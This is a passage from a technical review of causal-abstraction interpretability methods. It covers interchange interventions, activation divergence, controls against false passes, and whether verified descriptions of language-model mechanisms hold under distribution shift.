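They compared ordinary activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS. They measured the difference using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, and subtracted a baseline that compares the ordinary activations with themselves. All three methods moved the activations away from the ordinary ones, even where the interventions had the intended effect on the output.

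Some divergence is unavoidable. To test whether a network computes the AND-first formula, we have to set a to true while o1 is false, and no input does this. One of the main reasons to intervene is to separate variables that always occur together, and we couldn't do that if we allowed only combinations that occur naturally.

Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish harmless from harmful divergence. Divergence is harmless if later layers don't use the part of the activations that changed. It is also harmless if later layers use a changed value but the change doesn't move it across a threshold. Suppose a network uses only the sign of one activation, which tends to be about 1 when a second activation is low and about 4 when the second is high. A swap can combine a first activation of 1 with a high second activation. No input produces this pair, but the sign is still positive, so the network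 continues as before.

Divergence is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, because the output may then change as predicted but for the wrong reason. In an example from the paper, a network assigns inputs to class A if the sum of three neurons is above 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. To change an input's class from B to A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' average activations in the previous layer.

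| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of B now count as A, so the intervention seems to work. But for the first kind, the whole effect comes through the third neuron. That neuron is 0 for every ordinary input, so the network never normally produces the answer "A" this way.

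The effect may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network. C becomes more likely when the third neuron is active and when a signal from elsewhere is strong. Ordinary inputs never give C if the signal is below 1, but after the intervention, the first kind of B gives C once the signal exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tests only weak signals would see the intervention apparently affect only A and B. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

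One suggested safeguard is to replace the altered activations with the nearest mixture of ordinary activations from class A. In the example, this sets the third neuron to 0, and the altered input no longer counts as A, which confirms that the effect came from the unnatural pathway. But the mixture isn't necessarily a state the network could reach either. Halfway between the two kinds of A, all three neurons are 0, so the network would assign that point to B.

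The paper's main remedy adds a penalty to the search. After each swap, the high-level model specifies what value every variable should have. For each variable, the method finds ordinary inputs on which the variable has that value, averages their activations, and penalizes the swap if the variable's coordinates lie far from the average. Because each variable has its own average, the method can handle a swap that sets a to true and o1 to false, even though no input has both values.

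Grant and colleagues tried this on artificial data with ten classes, arranged on a two-by-five grid. With ordinary DAS, the earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions was 0.043 and the IIA was 98.1%. With the penalty alone as the training target, the distance fell to 0.024 and the IIA was 97.7%, with the difference in IIA within the margin of error. So the search could stay much closer to the ordinary activations with almost no loss of accuracy. When they trained on some of the classes and tested on others, the penalty also improved the IIA.

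These experiments use systems much simpler than a language model. The penalty also reduces all divergence along the chosen dimensions, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to distinguish harmful divergence from harmless. A parasite feature could still escape the penalty. The direction that controls verb number is active in ordinary sentences, so a swap that moves a singular subject's activations along it may produce activations that are normal for plural subjects and unusual only for that input.

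### Controls

No single control detects every kind of false pass. The table lists the main ones that these studies used or suggested.

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a network with random weights | A map flexible enough to supply the answers itself | Parasite features that depend on directions formed in training |
| Search for a variable that the network has no reason to compute | Flexible maps and parasite features | A parasite feature that happens to exist only for the proposed variable |
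| Test on pairs and words that the search didn't use | Memorized answers | Parasite features, which worked on new sentences and sums |
| Score pairs that should leave the output unchanged | Swaps that disturb more than the variable | Parasite features with well-separated groups |
| Remove the subspace and measure ordinary accuracy | A subspace that the network can do without | Subspaces that matter for some other reason |
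| Compare activations after the swap with ordinary ones | Normally silent neurons and directions | Swaps that end in a state some other input produces |
| Repeat the swaps in varied contexts | Side effects that depend on context | Side effects in contexts that nobody tried |

Searching for a nonsensical variable is probably the most useful of these, because it tests the map, the site, the training data and the network together. The nonsensical variable should resemble the real one as closely as possible. One that changes the answer by 3 instead of 10 is a good choice, because the inputs, the layer and the property that separates the inputs all stay the same. If the search succeeds equally well for both variables, the original score is no longer good evidence. If it succeeds only for the real one, the evidence is stronger, but the network may simply lack a direction that changes the answer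 by 3.

A failed control can also be misleading. A flexible map that succeeds on random weights may still have found a real variable in the trained network, and removing a real variable may have little effect if the network has a second copy. In both cases, the swap test is inconclusive and other evidence is needed.

That evidence can come from following the variable through the network. In the three-neuron example, we would check which neurons change with x on ordinary inputs and which feed into the output. Only h3 does both. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* used evidence about the mechanism as well as the final output to confirm the direction for name position in GPT-2 small. This takes much more work than a swap test and requires some prior knowledge of the circuit. Researchers have that knowledge for indirect object identification but lack it for most of what a language model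 does.

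## Does a pass on some inputs imply a pass on others?

A pass on some inputs does not imply a pass on others. Even if the network carries out the algorithm on every trusted input, it may do something else on any other input. Extending the result requires a further assumption about either the network or how the inputs shift.

### A branch that no test reaches

The small AND-first network described earlier passes every swap. Its output is z = h + x3, where h stores o1 AND o2, and z above 0.5 means "true". Suppose we add a fourth input, t, which is 0 on every trusted input, and change the output to z = h + x3 − 3t. When t is 0, the new term is 0, so the altered network matches the original on all eight trusted inputs and in all 64 swaps between them. When t is 1, the altered network outputs "false" for every input.

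More testing on the trusted inputs can't expose this branch, even if we test other variables or swap several at once. A swap changes the activation at the site, but t keeps its base-input value of 0. Instead of a separate input, t could be any property that the network can compute and that no trusted input has, such as the presence of a third name in a sentence.

Training could create a separate mechanism for inputs outside the trusted set, because the trusted inputs are usually a tiny part of the training data, or of the kinds of text in it. GPT-2 small learned from web pages, while the IOI sentences come from 15 templates, so training may well have rewarded a separate mechanism for sentences that the templates leave out. Training is less likely to have created one for inputs unlike anything in the training data, but it also did nothing to make the old mechanism work on them.

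Everything after a given layer depends on the input only through that layer's activations. So if a shifted input produces the same activations there as some trusted input, every later step and every later swap has the same result too. To carry the pass over to the shifted input, we would then only have to check that the two inputs have the same values for the algorithm's variables. In practice the activations will be similar at best, which is weaker evidence because a small difference can take a neuron across a threshold.

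### One network with two mechanisms

Wrong answers would reveal the branch above, but a branch can also keep every answer right. Suppose each input has a marker for context A or context B, and the network uses the same site, s, differently in each:

- In context A, s = o1 AND o2, and the output is s OR o3.
- In context B, s = o1 OR o3, and the output is s AND (o2 OR o3).

These are the AND-first and OR-first formulas, so accuracy is 100% in both contexts. We can test the claim that s holds a = o1 AND o2 by making swaps within and between the contexts, using fair, independent bits.

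| Base | Source | IIA on all pairs | IIA on informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | 100% |
| B | B | 68.75% | 33% |
| A | B | 75% | 67% |
| B | A | 56.25% | 67% |

The description is exact in A. In B it scores below 81.25%, which is what a neuron with no effect on the output would score. The last row has the lowest overall score because the B mechanism needs s to be true whenever o3 is true. For example, a swap from (0, 0, 0) in A into (0, 0, 1) in B should leave the output true, because a is false on both inputs. But the swap sets s to false, which makes the output false.

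If a share p of the inputs comes from B, and we draw bases and sources independently, the pooled score is

> IIA = 1 − 0.6875p + 0.375p²

With B at 1% of inputs, this gives a score of 99.3%. Every failure comes from the 2% of pairs that include a B input, and about a third of those pairs fail, but most researchers would attribute the missing 0.7% to the ordinary imperfection of a trained network. If B rises to 50% of inputs, the score drops to 75%, although the weights and the accuracy are unchanged.

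Averages can hide differences between inputs in language models too. Li and colleagues found that one description of how Gemma 2 retrieves an item from a list works well for items near either end and poorly for those in the middle, so its overall score depends on which positions the questions ask about.

One remedy is to limit each description to the inputs it fits. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) assigns different inputs to different high-level models, and measures the strength of the combined hypothesis by the share of inputs that get a model with internal steps. The remaining inputs get a trivial model, which doesn't describe how the network reaches its answer. The combinations covered more inputs than any single model when the required accuracy was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

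In the two-context network, we could assign the AND-first formula to A and leave B with the trivial model. The description would be exact and would cover 99% of inputs before the shift and 50% after it, so the shift would lower its coverage instead of its accuracy. This only helps if we know which inputs belong to B, and someone who has tested only A inputs doesn't know that B exists.

### When only the frequencies change

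Some distribution shifts add no new inputs and only change how common the existing ones are. An exact abstraction still holds after any such shift. If every swap between trusted inputs succeeds, every remaining swap still succeeds when some of those inputs become more common or are removed. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because a neural network is deterministic, so their exact relation doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

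An approximate abstraction can get worse, but only by a limited amount. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x before the shift and q(x) its frequency afterwards, and suppose that no input becomes more than W times as frequent. Let e(b, s) be 1 if the swap from source s into base b fails, and 0 if it succeeds. If we draw bases and sources independently, a pair's frequency is the product of two input frequencies, so it grows at most W² times. Adding up the failures gives

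> error after = Σ q(b) q(s) e(b, s) ≤ W² × Σ p(b) p(s) e(b, s) = W² × error before

If 1% of swaps fail before the shift and W is 3, at most 9% fail afterwards.

The two-context network doesn't reach this limit. When B rises from 1% to 3% of inputs, W is 3 and the error rises about threefold, from 0.68% to 2.03%, because nearly all of the failing pairs contain one B input and one A input. The error would rise ninefold, the most the bound allows, if swaps failed only when both inputs came from B. For the shift from 1% to 50%, W is 50 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain the error.

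The bound has several conditions:

- It applies to the true error, which researchers can only estimate. With 5,000 independent swaps, a standard inequality puts the true error within 1.9 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence. A measured 1% could therefore be 2.9%, and with W = 3 the limit becomes 26%.
- If only the bases shift and the sources still come from the old distribution, the factor is W.
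- If researchers match each source to its base, for example by changing one word, the factor depends on how much the frequency of each matched pair can grow.
- The error on informative pairs can grow more than W² times, because the shift may also make informative pairs rarer. If no input becomes more than V times rarer, the factor is at most W²V².

If the trusted distribution never produces an input x, p(x) is 0 and no finite W exists. If such inputs make up a share u of the shifted distribution, a share 1 − (1 − u)² of the pairs contains at least one of them, and all of those swaps might fail. With u = 5%, this adds 9.75 percentage points to the limit, raising it to 18.75% in the example with 1% and W = 3. If all the shifted inputs are new, the limit is 100%.

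The choice of swaps can also change. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats interchange intervention accuracy as an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and shows how much the distribution of interventions can matter. The experiment compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with smaller versions of it. In each swap, every neuron that the smaller version kept in one layer had some chance of taking its value from another image. The score was how often the two networks still agreed.

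One of the smaller versions kept the 256 of 512 neurons whose activations varied most. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, it agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9% on the same images with the same two networks. With 128 neurons, a version that merged neurons led the version that selected them by 95.6% to 91.7% under mild swaps, but the two were too close to separate under severe swaps.

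### What each kind of shift does to the mechanism

Under covariate shift, the correct rule stays the same, but the network's mechanism may change. If we replace the fair coins with biased ones within context A, the network computes the answer as before. If we move from context A to B, the correct answer for any o1, o2 and o3 stays the same, but the network computes it differently. Accuracy stays at 100% in both cases.

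Concept shift changes only the correct answers, so a network with frozen weights keeps the same activations, outputs and swap results. Suppose the correct answer becomes o1 AND o2. The AND-first network still outputs (o1 AND o2) OR o3, so it is wrong on the three inputs where o3 is true and o1 and o2 are not both true. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, while its IIA for the AND-first formula stays at 100%.

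The measured IIA can still change even though the network has not. The usual filter removes inputs the network answers wrongly, and after a concept shift those are different inputs. If the task becomes "give the repeated name", a network that always gives the other name fails on every IOI sentence, so the filter leaves nothing to test. Rewriting the high-level model to follow the new rule will also lower the score.

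The argument no longer applies if people retrain the network for the new rule, because the weights then differ. It also doesn't apply if they state the new rule in the prompt, because that changes the input and the network may well compute something else.

The high-level model may make no prediction under semantic shift. The IOI algorithm drops the repeated name and outputs the one that remains. If Mary, John and Tom go to the store and John gives somebody the bag, two names remain, so the algorithm has no output. A swap into this sentence then has no prediction to be checked against, and its IIA is undefined.

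We can extend the algorithm to three names in more than one way. One version outputs the first remaining name and another outputs the last. They agree on every two-name sentence, so no result from those sentences favours either. If the network fails a test with three names, it may be using a new mechanism, or we may have chosen the wrong extension.

### Abstractions designed to survive a shift

The W² bound becomes useless once a new input appears, however closely it resembles an old one. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, measure a shift by how far values move, so a small move to a value not seen before counts as a small shift. Their method learns an abstraction that should hold under all shifts up to a given size.

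They study causal models in general, such as a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, in which random factors from outside the model influence each variable. They call the probability distribution of these factors an environment. A low-level and a high-level model each have one, and definitions of abstraction differ in the environments for which the two routes from intervention to result must agree:

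- An exact abstraction, as Rubenstein and colleagues define it, requires agreement in one fixed environment.
- A robust abstraction requires agreement in every environment in a chosen set.
- A uniform abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced, requires agreement in every possible environment.

Uniform abstraction gives the most protection, but learning one from data would take samples from infinitely many environments. Robust abstraction is a compromise that needs samples from only one environment.

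The method learns a matrix T that translates the low-level variables into the high-level ones. For each candidate T, an opposing optimizer moves the sampled values, up to a fixed limit, to make the two routes disagree as much as possible. Training then adjusts T to reduce this worst-case disagreement. The limit applies to how far the new environment is from the old one, measured by Wasserstein distance, a version of the earth mover's distance that counts squared movements. Samples can move to values that nobody has observed, so the chosen set includes environments with new support. A limit near zero approximates an exact abstraction, and removing the limit approximates a uniform abstraction.

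Felekis and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let m be the size of the disagreement on the original samples under some intervention, and let r_L and r_H be the budgets for moving the low-level and high-level samples. Let ‖T‖ be the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. Averaged over interventions, the worst-case squared disagreement is then at most the average of

> (m + r_H + r_L × ‖T‖)²

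With m = 2, both budgets at 1 and ‖T‖ = 3, a squared disagreement of 4 can grow to at most 36. The proof assumes that T is linear, so moving a low-level sample by some distance moves its translation by at most ‖T‖ times that distance. It also assumes that a shift adds a displacement to the samples and leaves the rest of the calculation fixed. A hidden branch in a network violates this second assumption because it changes the calculation.

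A second theorem helps choose the budget by giving a radius around the sampled environment that contains the true one with high probability. For models with more than two variables, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 times as many samples, and with the thousands of activations in one layer of a language model, more data would hardly shrink it. The theorem covers only the error from having a limited sample of the current environment, so the researcher still has to guess how far the environment may shift in the future.

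In experiments, the robust method usually did better under added noise than the same method with a budget of zero. On two simulated problems with linear rules, the zero-budget version was slightly better without noise. On a non-linear version of the lung cancer problem, the robust method did better even without noise.

The best robust setting had a much clearer advantage over the best competitor on coloured images of digits than on real battery manufacturing data. On the digits, its error was 48 and the competitor's was 471. On the battery data, with noise added to every sample, the errors were 268 and 320, with standard deviations of about 140 to 150.

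However, these results are for the budget that performed best in each setting, and anyone facing an unknown shift would have to choose a budget without seeing such results. The budget that the theory recommends did worse, with an error of 215 on the digit images. When the researchers deliberately mismatched some interventions in the linear lung cancer problem, the recommended budget gave an error of 459, compared with 306 for a budget of zero. When they rotated the digit images by 30 degrees, the recommended budget gave a relative error of 102%, meaning the error was about as large as the quantities being predicted, while the best budget gave 28%.

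The method also requires knowledge of the causal structure of both models and of which interventions correspond. In a neural network, that correspondence is part of what researchers want to find out. This work therefore offers a useful definition for interpretability (agreement over a stated range of environments), but not yet a way to certify a description of a language model.

### Saying what a result covers

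A score doesn't show how a model computes on inputs outside the tested range, so researchers should at least state that range. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that every claim about a network's internals should specify the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions behind the claim, and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart).

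When the two-context network is tested only on A, the interventions replace the value of s with its value from another A run, and the estimand is the share of these swaps that succeed. The equivalence class contains every network that gives the same results in those swaps, whatever it does in B. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

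A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind each one. In about half of the cases, readers could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supported. In one recurring pattern, papers stated a finding from a single distribution as if it were general. The proportion depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the study counts as a strong causal claim but many researchers use loosely, so it is weak evidence of how many of the findings would fail on new inputs.

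Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this apparatus. Neel Nanda and others propose judging methods by whether they succeed at well-chosen practical tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success at a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed at that task but fail at the real goal. The AND-first description of the two-context network is one such explanation, since it would succeed at any task made of A inputs.

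The reply is correct, but it doesn't rule out the practical approach. A varied enough set of tasks would include some B inputs and expose the problem without a formal statement of the claim. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly meets the need. They say their framework can add predictions about which shifts will cause failures, but they haven't yet tested such predictions in advance.

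For those predictions they look to transportability, a theory that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to determine when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. Applying the theory requires knowing which mechanisms may differ between the two populations. A doctor may know that two groups of patients differ only in age, but researchers seldom have such knowledge about a network's trusted and shifted inputs, because which mechanisms differ is what they are trying to learn.

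## What happened when verified descriptions were tried on shifted inputs?

Researchers have tested a small number of verified descriptions on inputs of a different kind. A few worked almost as well as before, and others failed. In one case, the network still used the same components, but the stated algorithm no longer explained its answers.

Passing a test on shifted inputs with the original alignment means that the network still encodes the variable in the same place and in the same way. If the experimenter first refits the alignment to those inputs, a pass shows only that the algorithm fits them too.

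### Price comparisons in Alpaca

When Alpaca judges whether an amount lies within a price range, Boundless DAS finds a subspace that aligns with whether the amount is above the lower limit. *Interpretability at Scale* tested whether this alignment still holds when the range changes. The experimenters repeated the search with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, froze the rotation, and tested it on the range $2.51 to $5.51. The best interchange intervention accuracy was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, equal to Alpaca's task accuracy on each.

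The second range rules out the simpler explanation that the subspace records only whether the amount is above $5.49. On the first range, that would look the same as a comparison with the lower limit. On the second, with a base of $1.00 and a source of $4.00, the algorithm predicts "Yes" after the swap, because the source is above the new lower limit and the base is below the upper one. Under the simpler explanation, the swap would leave the answer at "No", because both amounts are below $5.49.

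The experimenters also tested the description that uses both limits under two changes to the prompt. One change added irrelevant text before the instruction, chosen from 20 pieces written by GPT-4. The other asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Alpaca's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.84 in both tests, and the best IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83.

These are the best scores over all layers and positions, so they don't show whether the best site moved. The experimenters therefore compared the scores at every site before and after each change. The correlation was 0.99 for the added text and 0.87 for the new answer words, which rose to 0.92 without the top three layers at the last position. Alpaca seems to make the comparisons as before and bring in the answer words only near the end.

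The paper also tests the description on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answers wrongly, and IIA is still 0.71. It contrasts this with Alpaca's accuracy on these inputs, which is zero by design. A better baseline is the score of about 0.5 that a random rotation reached in the main experiment. Against that baseline, the result is only moderate evidence that Alpaca still makes the comparisons when its answer is wrong.

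The most informative result came from a control experiment, which ran the same search on a randomly initialized copy of LLaMA, the model from which Alpaca was made. Some sites reached an IIA of up to 69%, about what a model would score by always giving the most common answer (66%). The score fell to 0% on every changed input. A learned rotation can exploit accidental structure in a network, and the drop on shifted inputs made this much clearer than the original score did.

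### New names in indirect object identification

Sutter and colleagues ran a similar comparison with non-linear maps. Their maps had reached 100% IIA on untrained Pythia models when the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. In a follow-up on the model with 410 million weights, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set.

With new names, even the non-linear map no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and a rotation scored reasonably high. The failure mentioned earlier therefore applies only to the untrained model, although the paper's main text omits this qualification.

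A plausible explanation is that the map for the untrained model had learned what each name's activations look like. This doesn't help with a new name, because an untrained network gives it an arbitrary pattern of activations. Training may give the network a more general signal for the order of the names, which a map can use whichever names appear.

But a map that works on new names can still be misleading, since parasite features also worked on new words.

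A failed search can also be misleading. Sutter and colleagues repeated the original experiment on five other training runs of the same model. In one of the runs that had learned the task, even the non-linear map found no alignment. They suspect they had trained the map poorly, since they had not tuned its settings much.

### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences for which the IOI algorithm fails:

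> When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy. John gave the bag to

Both names now occur twice, so dropping repeated names leaves no name to choose. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary the most frequent name. In both cases, GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name, though by a smaller margin than before.

Nainani and colleagues took the circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier work had found on ordinary sentences and ran it unchanged on the new ones. They also searched for a new circuit on each kind of sentence. To isolate a circuit, they replaced the signals on all other paths through the network with averages. Unlike an interchange intervention, this test measures how much of the network's behaviour the circuit reproduces and does not check the value of any variable. Their measure is the logit difference, which is the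 logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the other name's.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit, frozen | Refitted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The frozen circuit does better than the full model on the new sentences, though a faithful circuit should behave like the model. When the name Mary occurs three times, the model's logit difference corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of Mary, compared with about 24 to 1 for the circuit.

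The way the experimenters isolate the circuit explains this. Ordinary sentences repeat only John, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but not the corresponding paths from a repeated "Mary". When the new sentences are run through the isolated circuit, only John's repetition reaches the later heads, which suppress "John" and leave "Mary". In the full model, both repetitions reach them, and several heads give the two names roughly equal weight.

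The refitted circuits contain the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 new connections when the name Mary occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, and this is true of its components. But the frozen circuit predicts the model's confidence poorly, and the three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, so a researcher who knew only the algorithm could not have predicted what the model would do.

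It is only partly clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when the correct name comes first in the sentence, and one head in an early layer attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the mechanism to later work.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 uses addition to work out which month is six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Language models represent the months in a circle, so a natural hypothesis was that they move six steps around it instead.

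They first ran DAS separately on each task. In every task, the two quantities to be added were available at the prompt's last position just before the layer 18 MLP, with an IIA above 95%. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while the IIA for the result rose to 100%. The circle of months did not reappear at that position until layers 22 to 25, which suggests that the model doesn't use it for the addition.

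The same layer could still have held a different mechanism for each task, so Feucht and colleagues made swaps between tasks. If the tasks share a mechanism, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months should make the model answer "February", and at layer 18 it usually did. The predicted answer appeared in at least 40% of swaps for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was about the same as the model's accuracy without a swap.

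In the opposite direction, copying activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum should produce 14 instead of a month. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. For instance, 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the swaps produced 3 for the first sum and 15 for the second. The copied activations therefore carried the sum, not the month.

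These swaps also located some of the model's errors. When Llama gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition prompt still produced the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of swaps. In those cases, the model had added correctly but went wrong when converting the sum into a month.

Each of these swaps replaced the union of two subspaces, one fitted to each task, so the alignment was not frozen. The larger subspace can also carry more than the intended variable. But the predicted answers would be hard to get by accident. "February" is neither the base's answer nor the number 14 from the source, so to produce it the model has to process the copied sum as it would process a sum it had computed itself.

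Another experiment did keep part of the description fixed. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary sums, to read where a sum falls in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. Changing activations along the probes' directions then steered answers about months, weekdays and hours towards the intended targets. They had to multiply the signal's strength by 10 to get this effect, so these directions may account for only part of the computation. They also found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that take part in the addition in all four tasks.

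### Long lists

A description that fits short inputs can fail on long ones. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model can answer who loves pie. Earlier studies of lists with two or three such pairs found that the model retrieves the answer by position. It works out that pie is in the second pair, then looks up the person in that pair. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this account on lists of up to 20 groups, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

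They designed pairs of inputs for which rival accounts predict different answers. Here is one:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The swap copies the whole activation vector at the last word from the source into the base, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector holds a position, the model should retrieve "jam" from the second pair of the base. If it holds the name in the question, the model should retrieve "ale", which is paired with Ann in the base. If it holds a pointer to the answer itself, the model should retrieve "pie" from the base. An answer of "tea" would mean that the swap had no effect.

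In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. In many of the other cases, the model named something from a neighbouring group. The model seems to store an imprecise position there and to rely on the name or the pointer to correct it. Li and colleagues found the same weak region with their partition method.

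The swap replaced the entire vector, so a learned alignment map could not have caused this failure. The problem was the algorithm itself. The earlier experiments were unlikely to reveal it because they used lists of two or three pairs, which have at most one pair that isn't at an end.

The third account needed a separate check because copying a pointer to "pie" produces the same output as copying the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source inputs whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the base input. A swap just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but a swap one layer later did. The earlier layer must therefore hold a pointer, which can't retrieve a word that is missing from the base input.

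They then built a new high-level model that combines all three. For each group in the list, it adds up three terms:

> score = blurred position + bonus for the name + bonus for the pointer

The first term is a bell curve centred on the copied position, whose width depends on that position's place in the list. The bonuses go only to the groups that the name and the pointer pick out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to 70% of the data and compared the predicted probabilities with the network's on held-out data. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical probabilities, the combined model averaged 0.95. A model using only an exact position averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Adding the two bonuses to the exact position raised the average to 0.85, so the bell curve's spread also improves the predictions.

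The 0.95 shows that the repaired description fits lists of 20 groups, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the training and test lists were the same length. The two bonuses also have a separate weight for each place in the list, so they don't determine what would happen in a list of 40.

Another test kept the number of groups the same and added filler sentences between them. The balance of the three mechanisms changed little as the text grew to about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the name had less influence. At 10,000 added tokens, information about position had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The same three mechanisms were still present, but in different proportions, so weights fitted to short texts would give wrong predictions for long ones.

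### Simplified models of bracket matching

The same problem appears when researchers replace part of a network with something simpler. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly, using sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Attention heads compare vectors to determine how much weight to give each position. The researchers simplified the second-layer head by keeping only the few directions along which these vectors varied most on training sequences.

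The simplified model, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on any data, making the head attend only to the position with the highest score. This version matched the original on new patterns. It led to the opposite mistake on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

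They also trained larger models on Java code and tested them on deeper nesting and on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models again matched the originals less well on the new inputs. These experiments show that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs but differ in ways that matter on new ones, even when the original handles the new inputs well. None of the experiments used interchange interventions, so they don't establish that an alignment would fail in the same way.

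### Other tests

Some studies have tested transfer between grammatical constructions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) took a circuit for subject–verb agreement and swapped its activations between sentence templates. These swaps controlled the verb about as well as swaps within a template. The circuit also kept working after most changes to one of the templates, but not when an adverb was added before the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) chose its inputs more strictly. It trained DAS on all but one of a set of constructions, tested the result on the one left out, and divided the effect there by the effect on the training constructions.

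That division expresses the new effect relative to the old one, but it doesn't show how large an effect an arbitrary subspace would have. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) addressed this by reporting the effect of a DAS subspace only as the margin over the effect of a random subspace.

Other studies search for a circuit again on the new inputs and compare it with the original. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the circuits a language model uses to rate sentences on a scale, before and after rewording the instructions, which shouldn't matter much. Of the components that appeared in either circuit, more than 45% appeared in both. The paper takes this as evidence that the model uses the same components, but over half could still appear in only one circuit, and shared components can do different things.

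*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models nearly always failed on sums in verbal form when they didn't reuse their circuit for numerals, but reusing it did not guarantee a correct answer.

A low score on new inputs can mean that the search never found a working alignment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in two versions of a language model. On held-out problems, the swaps worked for 1 of 64 pairs in one version and 8 of 64 in the other. The study describes this as a failure to transfer reliably, but the scores on the data used to choose the alignment were also only 3.1% and 9.4%, so there was no working alignment to transfer.

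### Linear maps, symbolic tasks and mild shifts

The table sets the main experiments side by side. Their measures differ, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Shift | What stayed fixed | Trusted inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability at Scale* | New price range | Rotation | IIA 0.94 | IIA 0.95 |
| *Interpretability at Scale* | Added text or new answer words | Rotation | IIA 0.86 | IIA 0.83 |
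| Sutter and colleagues, trained model | New names | Non-linear map | Perfect IIA | Perfect IIA |
| Sutter and colleagues, untrained model | New names | Non-linear map | Perfect IIA | No alignment |
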